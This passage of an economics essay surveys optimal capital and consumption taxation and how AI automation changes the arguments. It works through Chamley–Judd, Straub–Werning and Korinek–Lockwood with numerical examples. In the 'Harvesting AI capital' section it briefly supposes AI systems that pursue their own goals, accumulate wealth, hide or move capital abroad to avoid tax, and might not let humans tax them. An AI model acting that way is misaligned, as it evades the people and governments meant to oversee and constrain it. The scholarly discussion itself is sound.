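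The problem is easiest to see when capitalists have logarithmic tastes, like the clerk who split her money between now and later. Such a capitalist spends 4 percent of her wealth every year and saves 96 percent, whatever return she expects. The planner owns no capital, so if it wants one unit at work next year it must leave capitalists with 1/0.96, or 1.0417 units, this year, because they will consume the rest. Workers therefore give up 1/β units now to get R* units next year. When their consumption is constant, this is worth doing up to the point where

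βR* = 1/β, so R* = 1/β²

With β at 0.96, R* is 1.0851, a pre-tax return of 8.51 percent. Capitalists still accept 4.17 percent after tax, so the government takes the other 4.34 points, or 51 percent of the pre-tax net return. The tax rate is 1/(1 + β), which is slightly more than half for any plausible degree of patience. The equivalent tax on wealth is 1 − β, or 4 percent a year.

The derivation of the zero tax let the planner turn one unit of workers' consumption into one unit of capital, although the unit has to pass through the hands of capitalists, who keep some of it. Judd's full theorem accounts for this with a shadow price, μ, on the requirement that capitalists save willingly. In a steady state the planner's condition is

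R* = 1/β + v·(μ_{t+1} − μ_t)

where v is the value of an extra dollar to a capitalist divided by its value to a worker. If μ settles down, the last term vanishes and the tax is zero. With logarithmic tastes μ rises by the same amount every year forever, and the last term stays at 0.043, which is exactly the gap that the tax fills.

This tax is almost the same as the one in the table's last row, where workers end up nearly 3 percent poorer than without a tax. A planner who cares only about workers and discounts the future by 4 percent a year still chooses it, because workers gain for years before they lose. When the government introduces the 50 percent tax, the capital stock has not yet shrunk, and workers' income jumps from 100 to 108.6. If capitalists save 96 percent of their wealth each year, it takes nearly thirty years for workers' income to fall below 100.

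Lansing (1999), in *Optimal redistributive capital taxation in a neoclassical growth model*, had already found that the tax stays positive when savers have logarithmic utility. He thought this was a special case. Such savers consider only the current return, so the planner cannot influence them with promises about future taxes. He expected the zero rate to return if their utility was even slightly different from logarithmic.

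### Savers who prepare for a future tax

Straub and Werning showed that the logarithmic case is instead the border between two very different outcomes. The outcome depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people raise next year's spending relative to this year's when the reward for waiting, R, rises by one percent. Logarithmic tastes have an elasticity of one.

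Suppose the government announces that it will raise the capital tax in twenty years. A capitalist now expects to be poorer then, which is a reason to save more. Each dollar she saves will also buy less, which is a reason to save less. These effects cancel when her elasticity of intertemporal substitution is one. Below one, the first effect is stronger, and she saves more until the tax rises. The extra capital raises wages in the meantime and gives the government more to tax, so the government gains by promising higher taxes later, and the best tax rises over time. Above one, capitalists save more when the government promises lower taxes later, and the best tax falls over time.

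This requires people to save more only in response to taxes in the distant future. A permanent increase in the tax still shrinks the capital stock at any elasticity.

Straub and Werning proved that when the elasticity is below one, the economy cannot settle at any ordinary steady state. The shadow price μ would have to be negative there, but it starts at zero and the planner's conditions never let it fall below zero. Instead, the tax rises toward a positive limit, capital shrinks toward the smallest stock that can still pay for public spending, and workers' consumption falls toward zero. In their simulation with an elasticity of 0.8, this takes about 200 years, and the annual tax ends up at about 85 percent of wealth, including that year's return.

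No government should follow this plan, because it helps workers at first but eventually leaves their descendants with almost nothing to consume. The planner chooses it because discounting gives very little weight to people living 200 years from now. Straub and Werning conjecture that a legal limit on the tax rate would stop the decline, with the tax staying at its limit and consumption remaining positive. Their proof still refutes the claim that Judd's model leads to a zero rate, and they report that economists consider an elasticity below one the most plausible.

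If the elasticity is above one, the tax does fall to zero, but an annual wealth tax can take centuries to drop below 1 percent. A 1 percent wealth tax takes a quarter of a 4 percent return. The closer the elasticity is to one, the longer the decline takes. In all these cases the planner wants to help workers at the expense of capitalists. A planner who cares enough about capitalists subsidizes capital instead.

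### A 100 percent tax that never ends

In Chamley's model, capital is taxed at the highest allowed rate during an opening phase. Chamley thought this phase had to end, because otherwise consumption would dwindle and the value of an extra dollar would grow without limit, which he called "absurd". Straub and Werning found that an endless 100 percent tax can be the best plan if the elasticity is below one and the government starts with enough debt. A large debt means high taxes on wages, so the planner would like to take more from capital. The rate is already at its cap, so the planner can take more only by keeping it there longer, and above a certain level of debt the planner never lowers it. A capital tax that ends could still fund the government, but the household would be worse off.

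The economy then has no steady state. Savers earn nothing after tax, and because they are impatient, they spend less every year. Straub and Werning give an example without public spending in which consumption, capital and working hours all shrink toward zero at a constant rate. Capping the capital tax below 100 percent doesn't restore a steady state, because the best tax on wages then rises every year.

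They also question the usual reading of the cases in which the capital tax does end. Economists normally assume that people's impatience is fixed. If it varies even slightly with how well off people are, an ordinary steady state with no capital tax takes one of two forms. Either private wealth has disappeared, leaving nothing to tax, or the government has built up enough assets to abolish the wage tax too. The familiar outcome, in which savers keep their wealth and a wage tax funds the government, requires impatience to be exactly constant.

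### Whether the planner must respect past savers

V. V. Chari, one of the economists who extended Chamley's result, accepts the mathematics but denies that it justifies existing taxes. In *Discussion of Straub & Werning’s Positive Long Run Capital Taxation* (2015), he points out that Chamley's planner can tax only wages and capital income, whereas rich countries can also tax consumption. A consumption tax reaches existing wealth when people spend it, without reducing the reward for new saving. Chari argues that a government with all three taxes available and well-functioning markets should not distort saving.

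He developed the reply in 2020 with Juan Pablo Nicolini and Pedro Teles. Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, explain it and call the difficulty the "period-zero problem". The planner in these models can bind itself for all future years, but it is free to ignore what earlier governments led savers to expect. It therefore tries to tax the wealth that already exists in the first year. If a direct levy is not allowed, it taxes that wealth indirectly, by taxing capital income for a long time. On this view, Straub and Werning's high tax rates are an indirect way of confiscating initial wealth.

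Chari, Nicolini and Teles instead require the planner to leave households with at least a given amount of initial wealth, measured by the well-being it brings them, because people saved expecting to have it. With this constraint and the preferences macroeconomists usually assume, the best tax on capital income is zero in every year, not only in the long run, and the consumption tax is constant. The planner may still impose one levy at the start if the constraint allows it.

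Barro and Chari estimate the gain from adopting the best tax plan in an economy resembling the United States, with a 38 percent tax on capital income and a 26 percent tax on wages. The plan cuts the capital tax to almost nothing at once and raises the wage tax to about 30 percent. Under one common assumption about tastes, the capital stock eventually grows by about 12 percent. The gain is between 0.62 and 0.82 percent of consumption, depending on the tastes assumed. The plan also includes a one-time levy of 13 or 16 percent of all wealth under the two assumptions for which they report it, which does not fit well with the idea of leaving capital untaxed.

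All households in this simulation are identical, so everyone who pays the higher wage tax also owns capital and benefits from the lower capital tax. A clerk with no savings would pay the higher wage tax and depend on higher wages to make up for it. The result also depends heavily on the constraint on initial wealth, which removes the motive that made a long capital tax attractive. Whether a government ought to respect that constraint is a moral and political question, and Barro and Chari admit that they do not explain what would make governments comply. They suggest that governments that repeatedly seize savings end up with very little capital.

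The Chamley–Judd argument applies best to people who save expecting an ordinary return. It is weaker for a fortune that nobody expected, such as a sudden rise in the value of an AI company's shares, because nobody planned around it.

### The ever-rising consumption tax

Atkeson and colleagues explain the zero rate by arguing that a capital tax acts like a consumption tax that rises every year. They argue that an ever-rising consumption tax could not be the best policy in a steady state, because people's responses to taxes don't change from year to year. Judd made a similar argument in a 1999 paper.

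Straub and Werning agree that the two taxes are equivalent and that prolonging a capital tax has a cost, but they deny that the cost grows without limit. They show that when the return to capital is fixed, each additional year of the tax costs only a bounded amount for every dollar it takes from initial wealth, however long it has lasted. A planner who wants to tax existing wealth would like a high consumption tax from the first day, but the cap on the capital tax keeps the equivalent consumption tax close to zero at first, so the planner makes up for it with higher rates later.

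Judd's 1999 paper also contains a proof that does not assume a steady state but does assume that a shadow price stays within fixed limits. Straub and Werning show that the growth of this price equals the gap between the return before and after tax, so assuming the price stays within limits already implies a tax that averages zero. They write that such proofs amount to "little more than assuming zero long-run taxes". Where the best tax stays at its cap forever, the price falls to zero and the assumption fails.

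The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020) that Judd reached zero through an unstated assumption about how saving responds to taxes, and that Straub and Werning reached a high rate through another, equally plausible one. He thinks both answers come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that has little consequence for actual tax policy.

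Straub and Werning's own simulations support him on the last point. They plotted the best tax for elasticities between 0.8 and 1.33, a range in which some paths end at zero and others at a very high rate. For the first 20 to 30 years, all the paths approach the same wealth tax of about 5 percent a year. With the simulations' β of 0.95, that is again about half of the net return. The paths diverge only afterward, and slowly. Governments do not plan tax rates two centuries ahead, so the early years of Judd's model are the more useful guide, and in those years the tax is high whichever side is right about the long run.

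### Savers who face risk and grow old

Households in the models so far know their future and never retire. In 1995 S. Rao Aiyagari studied households whose earnings vary unpredictably and who can neither insure against this nor borrow freely. They save as a precaution, so they are willing to hold capital at a return below 4.17 percent, say 3 percent. The variations in earnings average out across the economy, so the planner still wants capital to earn 4.17 percent before tax. A 28 percent tax on that return leaves savers with 3 percent.

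Aiyagari's tax would be useful even if the government did not want to redistribute, because it stops people from accumulating more capital than is efficient. His argument also differs from the insurance argument of the new dynamic public finance, because the government in his model does not insure anyone. If AI makes jobs less secure and people save more in response, the tax has more excess saving to correct. But his argument also relies on a steady state, and under common assumptions about preferences, the optimal policy in models of this type may not lead to a steady state.

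In *Taxing Capital?* (2009), Conesa, Kitao and Krueger combined uninsured risk and permanent differences in productivity with a realistic life cycle, in which people start work, retire and die. In their model, the best tax rate on capital income was 36 percent, together with a tax of roughly 23 percent on wages above a $7,200 deduction, when the average household earned $42,000. The capital tax rate is almost the same as the 38 percent that Barro and Chari would abolish.

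Conesa and colleagues attribute the high rate mainly to the life cycle, not to risk. A family that lives forever doesn't need to save for old age, but real people build up wealth while they work and spend it in retirement. They also respond differently to an earnings tax at thirty than at sixty. A capital tax is a crude substitute for an earnings tax that varies with age, so the rate reaches 36 percent partly because the earnings tax in the model can't vary that way.

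### Which assumptions matter for AI

Judd's division into owners who save and workers who spend their wages oversimplifies countries where many employees have pension funds. It would be more accurate in an economy where a few people own the AI capital and everyone else lives on wages or transfers. Judd's zero rate would then depend on those few owners planning for their descendants and responding strongly to distant taxes. A founder whose fortune is a stake in one company, and who leaves the profits in it out of habit, is closer to a saver with a constant saving rate. For such savers, Straub and Werning obtain a wealth tax of 1 − β, or 4 percent a year, regardless of the fraction they save. Korinek and Lockwood propose a tax for the case where AI systems accumulate wealth on their own account. The planner might not value those systems' consumption at all.

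The economy reaches a steady state because machines need workers to run them. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine earns less than the last, until the return falls to 4.17 percent and capitalists stop adding to the stock. If AI agents can do the workers' jobs and help build more machines, the return may stay above 4.17 percent however much capital there is. Owners then keep accumulating, and a capital tax slows growth instead of reducing the stock to a lower level. Judd's and Chamley's original theorems do not cover that economy, since both assume a steady state.

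The workers in Judd's model oppose taxing capital only because capital raises their wages. In the table, the 50 percent tax cost them 14 in wages and returned 11 in transfers. If AI agents can fully replace a claims clerk, a larger stock of agents does not make her more productive and may push her pay down. A tax that reduced the number of agents would therefore cost her little or nothing in wages, and she would still receive the transfer. A nurse who treats more patients with better diagnostic software is in the position Judd described, so a tax that left the hospital with less of that software would lower her pay.

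## The case for taxing consumption and rents instead of machines

A tax that leaves a hospital with less diagnostic software lowers its nurses' pay, but the government may still want a share of what the software earns for its owners. Korinek and Lockwood would collect that share by taxing the owners' spending. They would also tax rents heavily and leave the software untaxed. They argue that taxing what firms use in production wastes resources, and that a consumption tax can raise the same money from the same people without that waste.

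### Why firms' purchases should go untaxed

Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), proved that a government able to tax everything households buy and sell should not tax what firms buy from one another. Economists call this result production efficiency. It was surprising because such a government cannot charge each person a fixed sum, so its taxes must distort how much people work and what they buy. Economists knew that adding another distortion can help when some are unavoidable, but Diamond and Mirrlees showed that distorting production does not.

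Suppose a clerk costs an insurer $55,000 a year to process complicated claims, and an AI agent could do the job for $50,000. A 20 percent tax on agents raises the agent's price to $60,000, so the insurer keeps the clerk. The government collects nothing, and the economy spends $55,000 of resources on a job that needs $50,000. If the government instead repeals that tax and raises $5,000 by taxing the insurer's policies, the insurer switches to the agent, customers pay what they paid before, and the government gains $5,000 at nobody's expense. The clerk takes another job. If enough clerks do the same to lower their wage, the government can cut the tax on clerks' wages until their take-home pay recovers.

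The general proof is by contradiction. If the best possible taxes left the economy producing less than it could, the government could slightly raise an equal payment to everybody. People would buy a little more, the economy could produce it, and everyone would be better off, so those taxes could not have been the best. The policies that *Optimal Inefficient Production* traces to the theorem include equal taxes on all industries, free trade, and no taxes on goods that firms use to make other goods.

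The theorem assumes that the government can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate. In practice, earnings taxes depend on income, not occupation, so a government cannot easily cut the tax for displaced clerks alone. The argument for an automation tax starts from this limitation. Diamond and Mirrlees also assume that no pure profit reaches households. If the agent's provider earns a rent and its shareholders keep it, a tax on agents falls partly on those shareholders. That tax may be worth some waste if the government has no better way to reach them. Taxing rents directly is a better way, so a good rent tax strengthens the case for exempting machines.

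A general capital tax is compatible with production efficiency. Households sell firms the use of their savings much as they sell their labor. Taxing all capital income at one rate changes how much capital the economy has, but firms still use that capital efficiently. An automation tax violates production efficiency because it taxes AI agents at a higher rate than offices. Korinek and Lockwood therefore need a separate argument against a general capital tax.

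Taxes on inputs also cascade, because each firm pays tax on a price that already includes the tax its supplier paid. Suppose a model provider sells tokens to a software company, which sells a claims system to an insurer, which sells policies to households. Each firm adds $100 of value, and the government takes 10 percent of every sale. The tokens cost $110, the claims system $231 and the policy $364.10. The tax has added 21 percent to the final price. If one company did all three jobs, the policy would cost $330, so the tax rewards companies for merging. A 10 percent value-added tax gives $330 in either case, because each business gets back the tax on its purchases. In their policy article, Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company. The article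 states that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

### What a consumption tax takes from workers and owners

People in Korinek and Lockwood's model live forever and differ in how much they produce per hour and how much wealth they start with. The government can set flat taxes on wages, consumption and the normal return to capital, and impose a one-time levy on starting wealth. It pays everyone the same transfer and can own capital itself.

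In this model, a constant consumption tax at rate τ_C has the same effects as a wage tax and a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at rate τ_C / (1 + τ_C). A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent wage tax plus a 20 percent levy. The tax raises prices by 25 percent, so the equal salaries of the two clerks, Ruth and Tom, buy 20 percent less, as they would under the wage tax. Tom's $500,000 of shares still pay him $40,000 a year, but that now buys what $32,000 did before. The levy would have left him with $400,000 of shares, which pay $32,000. If Ruth starts saving from her salary, she earns the full 8 percent under either system.

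The consumption tax brings in $8,000 a year from Tom's spending, while the levy brings in $100,000 at once, which earns $8,000 a year if the government invests it. Because Tom pays the consumption tax when he spends, the tax office does not need to know how he got the shares, or even that he has them. That weakens the argument for taxing interest as a substitute for a tax on hidden inheritances.

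### Abolishing the capital tax without a loser

Korinek and Lockwood then show that a government that taxes the normal return can abolish that tax and make everyone better off. It introduces a consumption tax just high enough to take from existing wealth what the capital tax would have taken over the years. This alone would reduce what an hour's pay buys, so the government cuts the wage tax to compensate. An hour's pay buys (1 − τ_L) / (1 + τ_C) of what it would buy without taxes, where τ_L is the wage tax rate and τ_C is the consumption tax rate. With a 36 percent wage tax and no consumption tax, that fraction is 0.64. If the government introduces a 25 percent consumption tax, cutting the wage tax to 20 percent keeps the fraction there, because 0.80 / 1.25 = 0.64.

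Everyone can still afford what they consumed before and now earns the full return on saving. Those who respond by saving more are better off. Kaplow's reform, which replaced a tax on later goods with a higher earnings tax, works similarly. But Kaplow's clerk and surgeon differed only in earning ability, whereas this reform also covers people who start with different amounts of wealth.

Korinek and Lockwood list three assumptions that the result needs. Rich and poor must respond to the return on saving in the same proportion, each person's productivity must stay constant over time, and everyone must be able to borrow. A young clerk who has no savings and cannot borrow gains nothing when the capital tax ends, and she may lose from the taxes that replace it. The model also has no old people. An 85-year-old retiree who will spend his savings within five years would have paid little further tax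 on his interest, but he pays the new consumption tax on all his savings as he spends them.

Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a new consumption tax is a levy on wealth that people built up under other rules. They do not recommend an open levy, because owners could call it expropriation. But a sudden 25 percent consumption tax cuts what Tom's shares can buy by a fifth, as an open levy of 20 percent would. The consumption tax is less visible and he pays it gradually, but he could still call it expropriation.

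People will also save less if they expect the rate to rise again. Suppose they expect a 25 percent consumption tax to reach 40 percent in ten years. A dollar saved at 5 percent over that period will buy only as much as a dollar saved at 3.8 percent would under a constant tax, so the expected increase discourages saving as much as a 24 percent tax on the return. Straub and Werning discuss this equivalence between capital taxes and rising consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood keep tax rates constant to simplify their model, but they recommend that governments move from taxing wages to taxing consumption as AI spreads. If governments do this gradually, the consumption tax will work partly as a capital tax for years while it rises. Raising the rate all at once would avoid this, but the levy on existing wealth would be larger.

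### As wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood define Stage 1 as the period in which AI displaces workers but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. They expect labor taxes to become inadequate during this stage. In their formula for the most revenue a labor tax can raise, ε measures how strongly people respond to taxes. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the capital share is 40 percent and 18 percent when it is 80 percent. Raising these amounts would require extreme tax rates of 77 and 91 percent of wages. The rate rises as the labor share falls because a cut in working hours then reduces output only a little. With ε at 1, the two maximums fall to 38 and 17 percent, so a high capital share limits revenue however strongly people respond.

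All levels of government in the United States together collect about 25 percent of output in taxes. By this formula, with ε at 0.5, labor taxes could no longer raise that much once the capital share passed 71 percent. Korinek and Lockwood note that output would probably be much larger by then, so labor tax revenue could still grow in dollars. They still expect pressure for other taxes, because planners in these models care about how incomes compare.

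Raising the same 25 percent of national income entirely from consumption would take a tax of about 37.5 percent on top of prices, since Americans consume about two thirds of national income. That is not far above some European value-added taxes. But if owners of AI capital saved so much that consumption fell to a third of national income, the rate would have to be 75 percent.

The consumption tax also accounts for more of the redistribution as wealth comes to matter more than earning ability. The planner raises it until an extra dollar is worth as much to people who started with more wealth as it is to others. The planner may also have to subsidize wages to keep work worthwhile. In the example above, a consumption tax of 100 percent would require a wage subsidy of 28 percent to keep the purchasing power of an hour's pay at 0.64, because 1.28 / 2 is 0.64. A worker would notice no difference,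 but Tom's wealth would buy half as much. Korinek and Lockwood treat such extreme combinations as showing the direction for policy rather than as a plan.

### An economy without work

In the limiting case, AI does all the work and output is simply proportional to capital, Y = AK. Nobody earns wages, so all differences in income come from differences in the wealth people start with. A consumption tax cannot discourage work, because there is none, and at a constant rate it does not discourage saving. Each person's consumption is

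c = x / (1 + τ_C) + C·τ_C / (1 + τ_C)

where x is what the person takes out of her capital each year to spend and C is average consumption, which determines the equal transfer. Suppose half of the people own all the capital and take out 100 a year each, and the other half own nothing.

| Consumption tax | Consumption of an owner | Consumption of a non-owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 90 | 10 |
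| 100% | 75 | 25 |
| 900% | 55 | 45 |

In the model, as the rate rises without limit, everyone approaches 50, and investment stays the same as it would be without a tax.

No government could collect a consumption tax of 900 percent. People would buy on the black market, or make at home what they used to buy. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves the time spent washing dishes by hand untaxed. The loss from such changes grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 100 percent tax causes about sixteen times the loss of a 25 percent tax.

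Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing some goods more than others to limit the damage from high consumption taxes. Governments could tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, at higher rates than goods that are easy to sell on the black market. They could also tax goods that go with time-consuming activities, because they cannot tax the time itself. Most economists think such refinements are not worth the trouble today, because governments keep tax rates low to avoid discouraging work, and at low rates the damage is small. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is not convinced that the refinements would be worth it in an AI economy either, though he calls the question hard to settle.

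If evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go, Korinek and Lockwood accept that the government should set it at that limit and add a tax on the normal return to capital. The first percentage point of capital tax moves money from large owners to everyone and does almost no harm, because it barely distorts when savers choose to spend. The harm grows with the rate, so the government should stop raising it when a further increase would do more harm than the extra redistribution is worth. The best rate is higher if ownership is more unequal and lower if saving responds more strongly to the tax.

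The economist Tom Holden, quoted in Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Taxation in a strong AI world*, argues that capital taxes would do more harm in an economy where capital is nearly the only input, because they would lower the growth rate of output, whereas today they lower only its level. Suppose capital earns 8 percent and people have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96. The economy grows by 3.7 percent a year without a capital tax and by 1.8 percent with a 25 percent tax on the return. After 30 years, the taxed economy is 43 percent smaller. People who own no capital might still prefer the tax because they receive more in the early years, but their gain relative to having no tax shrinks every year.

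### Taxing rent

Cowen would tax good homes in sought-after locations, along with yachts, paintings and health care. A tax on the location is a tax on rent, because nobody can produce more land in the center of a city. Korinek and Lockwood add other things in fixed supply, such as rights to radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and datasets that nobody can replicate. They extend the argument to monopoly profits, which companies do not need in order to invest.

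In principle, a government can tax rent without measuring the normal return by using a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but not the interest. Suppose investors require an 8 percent return, and a data center that costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year faces a 50 percent cash-flow tax. The deduction saves the company $50 million in tax, so the government in effect pays half the cost. It then takes half the earnings, or $10 million a year. Investors receive the other $10 million on the $50 million they put in, so they still earn 20 percent. Of the government's $10 million, $4 million is the normal return on the half it financed and $6 million is half of the rent. If the data center earned only $8 million a year, investors would still get the 8 percent they require and would still build it.

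For the tax to work this way, the government must also bear half of the losses. A start-up with no other income to deduct from would need a $50 million check from the government. Korinek and Lockwood think this equal treatment of gains and losses is hard to achieve. They also warn that a 20 percent return may compensate investors for the risk that the data center would fail, in which case it is not rent.

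Existing corporate taxes approximate a rent tax because companies can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment. If companies borrow to buy machines and the law lets them write the machines off faster than they wear out, the tax on the investment can become negative, which means the government is subsidizing the machines.

If officials cannot tell rent from the normal return, they may have to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that, when the consumption tax is capped, the best single rate is higher than it would be without rent, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does not harm the economy. The best rate rises as rent grows and as fewer people own it.

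### Wealth that nobody spends

A consumption tax raises little from an owner who spends little. Suppose a founder has $100 billion in AI shares that earn 8 percent a year, and spends $100 million a year including tax. A 25 percent consumption tax would raise $20 million a year, or 0.25 percent of the founder's $8 billion return. A 20 percent tax on the return would raise $1.6 billion.

Supporters of the consumption tax can answer that the government is only collecting the money later. The founder's unspent billions grow at the full return, and the government will get a fifth of what he or his heirs eventually spend, so it loses nothing in present value. It could also borrow against the future revenue. But this argument holds only if somebody eventually spends the fortune, and a clerk who has lost her income needs help before then.

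If nobody ever spends the founder's fortune, he pays no consumption tax, but he also uses up nothing that others could have consumed. In today's economy his capital would still raise other people's wages. In an economy without wages it would not, and people without capital would have no income to buy what it produces. Cowen doubts that owners could keep all the gains, because a company that hoards its output makes no profit, so it must cut prices until others can buy. But AI companies could instead sell to one another or use their output to build more data centers.

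### Harvesting AI capital

In what Korinek and Lockwood call Stage 2, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes. They model this stage with an AI entity that owns all the capital. They suggest this could happen if AI systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few owners had all the consumption they wanted and reinvested everything else. In the model, people's only income is what the government takes from the entity, and the planner gives no weight to the entity's goals.

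The entity spends a fixed share of its output on those goals, whatever the tax, and reinvests the rest. The government cannot tax that spending. If it could, Korinek and Lockwood would tax it as they tax human consumption. Suppose that, after the entity's own spending, every $100 of capital becomes $120 a year later. The government takes a fraction τ of the $120, gives it to people, and leaves the rest to grow. Korinek and Lockwood compare the capital to a growing tree that the government can harvest more now or more later.

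Let G be the growth factor before tax, here 1.2. With logarithmic tastes, the planner wants people's consumption to grow by a factor of β·G a year, because each dollar it leaves untaxed becomes G dollars and people give next year a weight of only β. The capital, and therefore the revenue, grows by a factor of (1 − τ)·G. If the tax rate is constant, these two factors must be equal, so

τ = 1 − β

which is 4 percent when β is 0.96. The tax applies to the whole $120, including the original $100, so it is close to a wealth tax. It takes $4.80, or 24 percent of the $20 gain.

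If people's intertemporal elasticity of substitution, η, is not one, the formula becomes 1 − β^η·G^(η−1). In Korinek and Lockwood's example, with η at 0.5 and G still at 1.2, the tax is about 11 percent.

| | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital including the year's gain | 4% | 10.6% |
| Same tax as a share of the gain | 24% | 63% |
| Growth of the capital per year | 15.2% | 7.3% |
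| First payment to people, per $100 of capital | $4.80 | $12.67 |
| Payment 30 years later | $335 | $106 |

People with the lower elasticity dislike large differences between their consumption now and later. Since they will be much richer in 30 years in any case, they prefer to consume more now. Under the higher tax, they receive more for nearly 14 years and less after that. The elasticity matters more as AI becomes more productive. If $100 became $150 in a year, the tax would stay at 4 percent for an elasticity of one but rise to 20 percent for an elasticity of 0.5.

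Straub and Werning obtain the same 4 percent rate for Judd's model when capitalists have logarithmic utility. In both models the owners save a fixed share of their wealth regardless of the tax, and the planner cares only about the people who receive the revenue. This share affects the growth the planner wants and the growth of the capital equally, so it cancels out and the rate is 1 − β.

The formula is therefore simple partly because the owners never react to the tax. Straub and Werning found that capitalists with other preferences would change their saving years before a tax increase, and an AI entity that planned ahead might do the same. It might also move its capital abroad or hide it, which the model does not allow.

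Today's corporate taxes could not raise this revenue. Korinek and Lockwood point out that an AI company that ran itself and reinvested its surplus might report almost no taxable profit, so a tax would have to cover everything it accumulates. They therefore consider taxes on computing power and robots more suitable for Stage 2 than for Stage 1.

### Owning instead of taxing

The same formula applies if a nonprofit or a government runs the AI system for everyone's benefit. The operator would spend nothing on other goals, pay out a fraction 1 − β of its resources each year and reinvest the rest, much as a university spends a few percent of its endowment each year.

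Korinek and Lockwood also favor public or widely shared ownership well before that point. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies, governments could give every citizen a stake, or companies could promise in advance to share exceptional profits. They see these measures as insurance, because the shares would become more valuable if AI replaced workers and wage tax revenue shrank. If AI progress stalls, the shares earn little, but the government can still tax wages. A fund that pays the market price does not tax anyone's investment, but that price already includes the growth investors expect. The fund therefore protects the public against surprises more than it redistributes existing gains. Buying the shares below market value would redistribute more, but it would be a levy on the owners.

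### Displaced workers and legitimacy

Weinzierl, who commented on an earlier draft, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but doubts that this would be a major change. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax. In the United States, people can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, so for most households the income tax already resembles a progressive consumption tax. If AI makes everyone much richer, he expects modest rates to be enough. Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this argument, and in the published paper they now write that current tax systems may be relatively well prepared.

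Weinzierl worries more about what happens to displaced workers. In the model, everyone receives the same unconditional payment because the government has no other way to redistribute. Weinzierl suspects that this payment would not do enough to help societies adjust, and would prefer to subsidize work, including low-paid work that people find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and M. Juelfs, which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to do it, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off choosing freely. A consumption tax could fund either policy, so this disagreement does not affect what to tax.

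Weinzierl's other objection is that taxes also help make a political and economic system legitimate to its citizens. A capital tax may discourage some investment and still be worthwhile if people would otherwise reject a system in which a few owners receive most of the income. He thinks this is why most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits despite economists' advice, and he expects the motive to be stronger when AI has made its owners very rich. If he is right, it matters that people can see owners being taxed. A consumption tax that reaches a founder's fortune decades later might equal a capital tax in present value and still fail to satisfy voters. Weinzierl does not estimate how much legitimacy a capital tax adds, so his argument supports having such a tax but not any particular rate.

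He also questions whether the harvest is possible. If humans still control AI systems in Stage 2, he expects so much abundance that the damage from taxing capital would be a minor concern. If they do not, he asks why the systems would allow anyone to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can always collect. That assumption is safest when a government or nonprofit already owns the systems, but then the harvest is a rule for paying out public income, not a tax.

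## The case for taxing automation to protect displaced workers

The principle of production efficiency is that governments should not tax firms' purchases. It assumes that a government can cut taxes for displaced clerks alone, but a real earnings tax cannot do this. Supporters of an automation tax therefore want to help displaced workers by taxing the machines that replace them, which raises the workers' wages. The tax wastes some output, but it lets the government redistribute more through the earnings tax or reduce the damage that the earnings tax does.

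The economist Hisahiro Naito made the general argument in 1999. In his model, as Bastani and Waldenström explain, industries need different kinds of labor, so what people buy affects what each kind of worker earns. He found that a government may do well to subsidize goods that low-skilled workers make, or to employ them in public enterprises, because both policies make their labor scarcer and raise their pay. A tax on machines that compete with low-skilled workers has the same effect.

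### How a tax on agents helps clerks

Suppose an insurer employs equal numbers of claims clerks, who earn $20 an hour, and actuaries, who calculate premiums and earn $40. AI agents replace clerks but make actuaries more productive, because actuaries have more processed claims to study. Everyone works 40 hours a week, so a clerk earns $800 and an actuary $1,600. Working 40 hours is as unpleasant as losing $400, and working 20 hours is as unpleasant as losing $100. (The cost of effort rises with the square of the hours.)

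The government wants to tax actuaries and give the money to clerks, but it sees only what people earn. An actuary can work 20 hours, earn $800 like a clerk, and collect the clerk's payment. If the government moves $250 from each actuary to each clerk, a full-time actuary has $1,350 to spend, or $950 after subtracting the cost of her effort. An actuary who imitates a clerk has $1,050 to spend and subtracts $100 for effort, which also leaves $950. With a larger transfer, actuaries would be better off imitating clerks, so clerks cannot get more than $1,050.

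Now the government taxes agents. The insurer uses fewer of them, clerks' wages rise to $21 an hour, and actuaries' wages fall to $38. The combined weekly wages of a clerk and an actuary fall by $40. The government collects $24 of this in tax, and the other $16 is wasted because clerks now do work that agents could do more cheaply. But an actuary must now work 22 hours to earn a clerk's weekly pay of $840, which costs her $122 of effort instead of $100. This makes it less attractive for actuaries to imitate clerks, so the government can narrow the gap in spendable income, leaving clerks with $1,053 a week and actuaries with $1,331.

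The clerk's gain does not come from the higher wage itself, since the government could have given her the same money as a transfer. It comes from the two extra hours that an imitator has to work. A larger tax adds more hours, but its waste grows faster:

| Clerk's wage | Actuary's wage | Hours an actuary needs to earn a clerk's pay | Waste per clerk and actuary | Change in a clerk's weekly spending |
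|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $40 | 20.0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20.50 | $39 | 21.0 | $4 | +$3.26 |
| $21.00 | $38 | 22.1 | $16 | +$3.08 |
| $22.00 | $36 | 24.4 | $64 | −$7.31 |

In the example, people change their hours only when they imitate others. Real governments also deter imitation by taxing low earnings at high marginal rates, for instance by withdrawing benefits quickly as pay rises, which leads clerks to work less. An automation tax reduces the need for these high rates.

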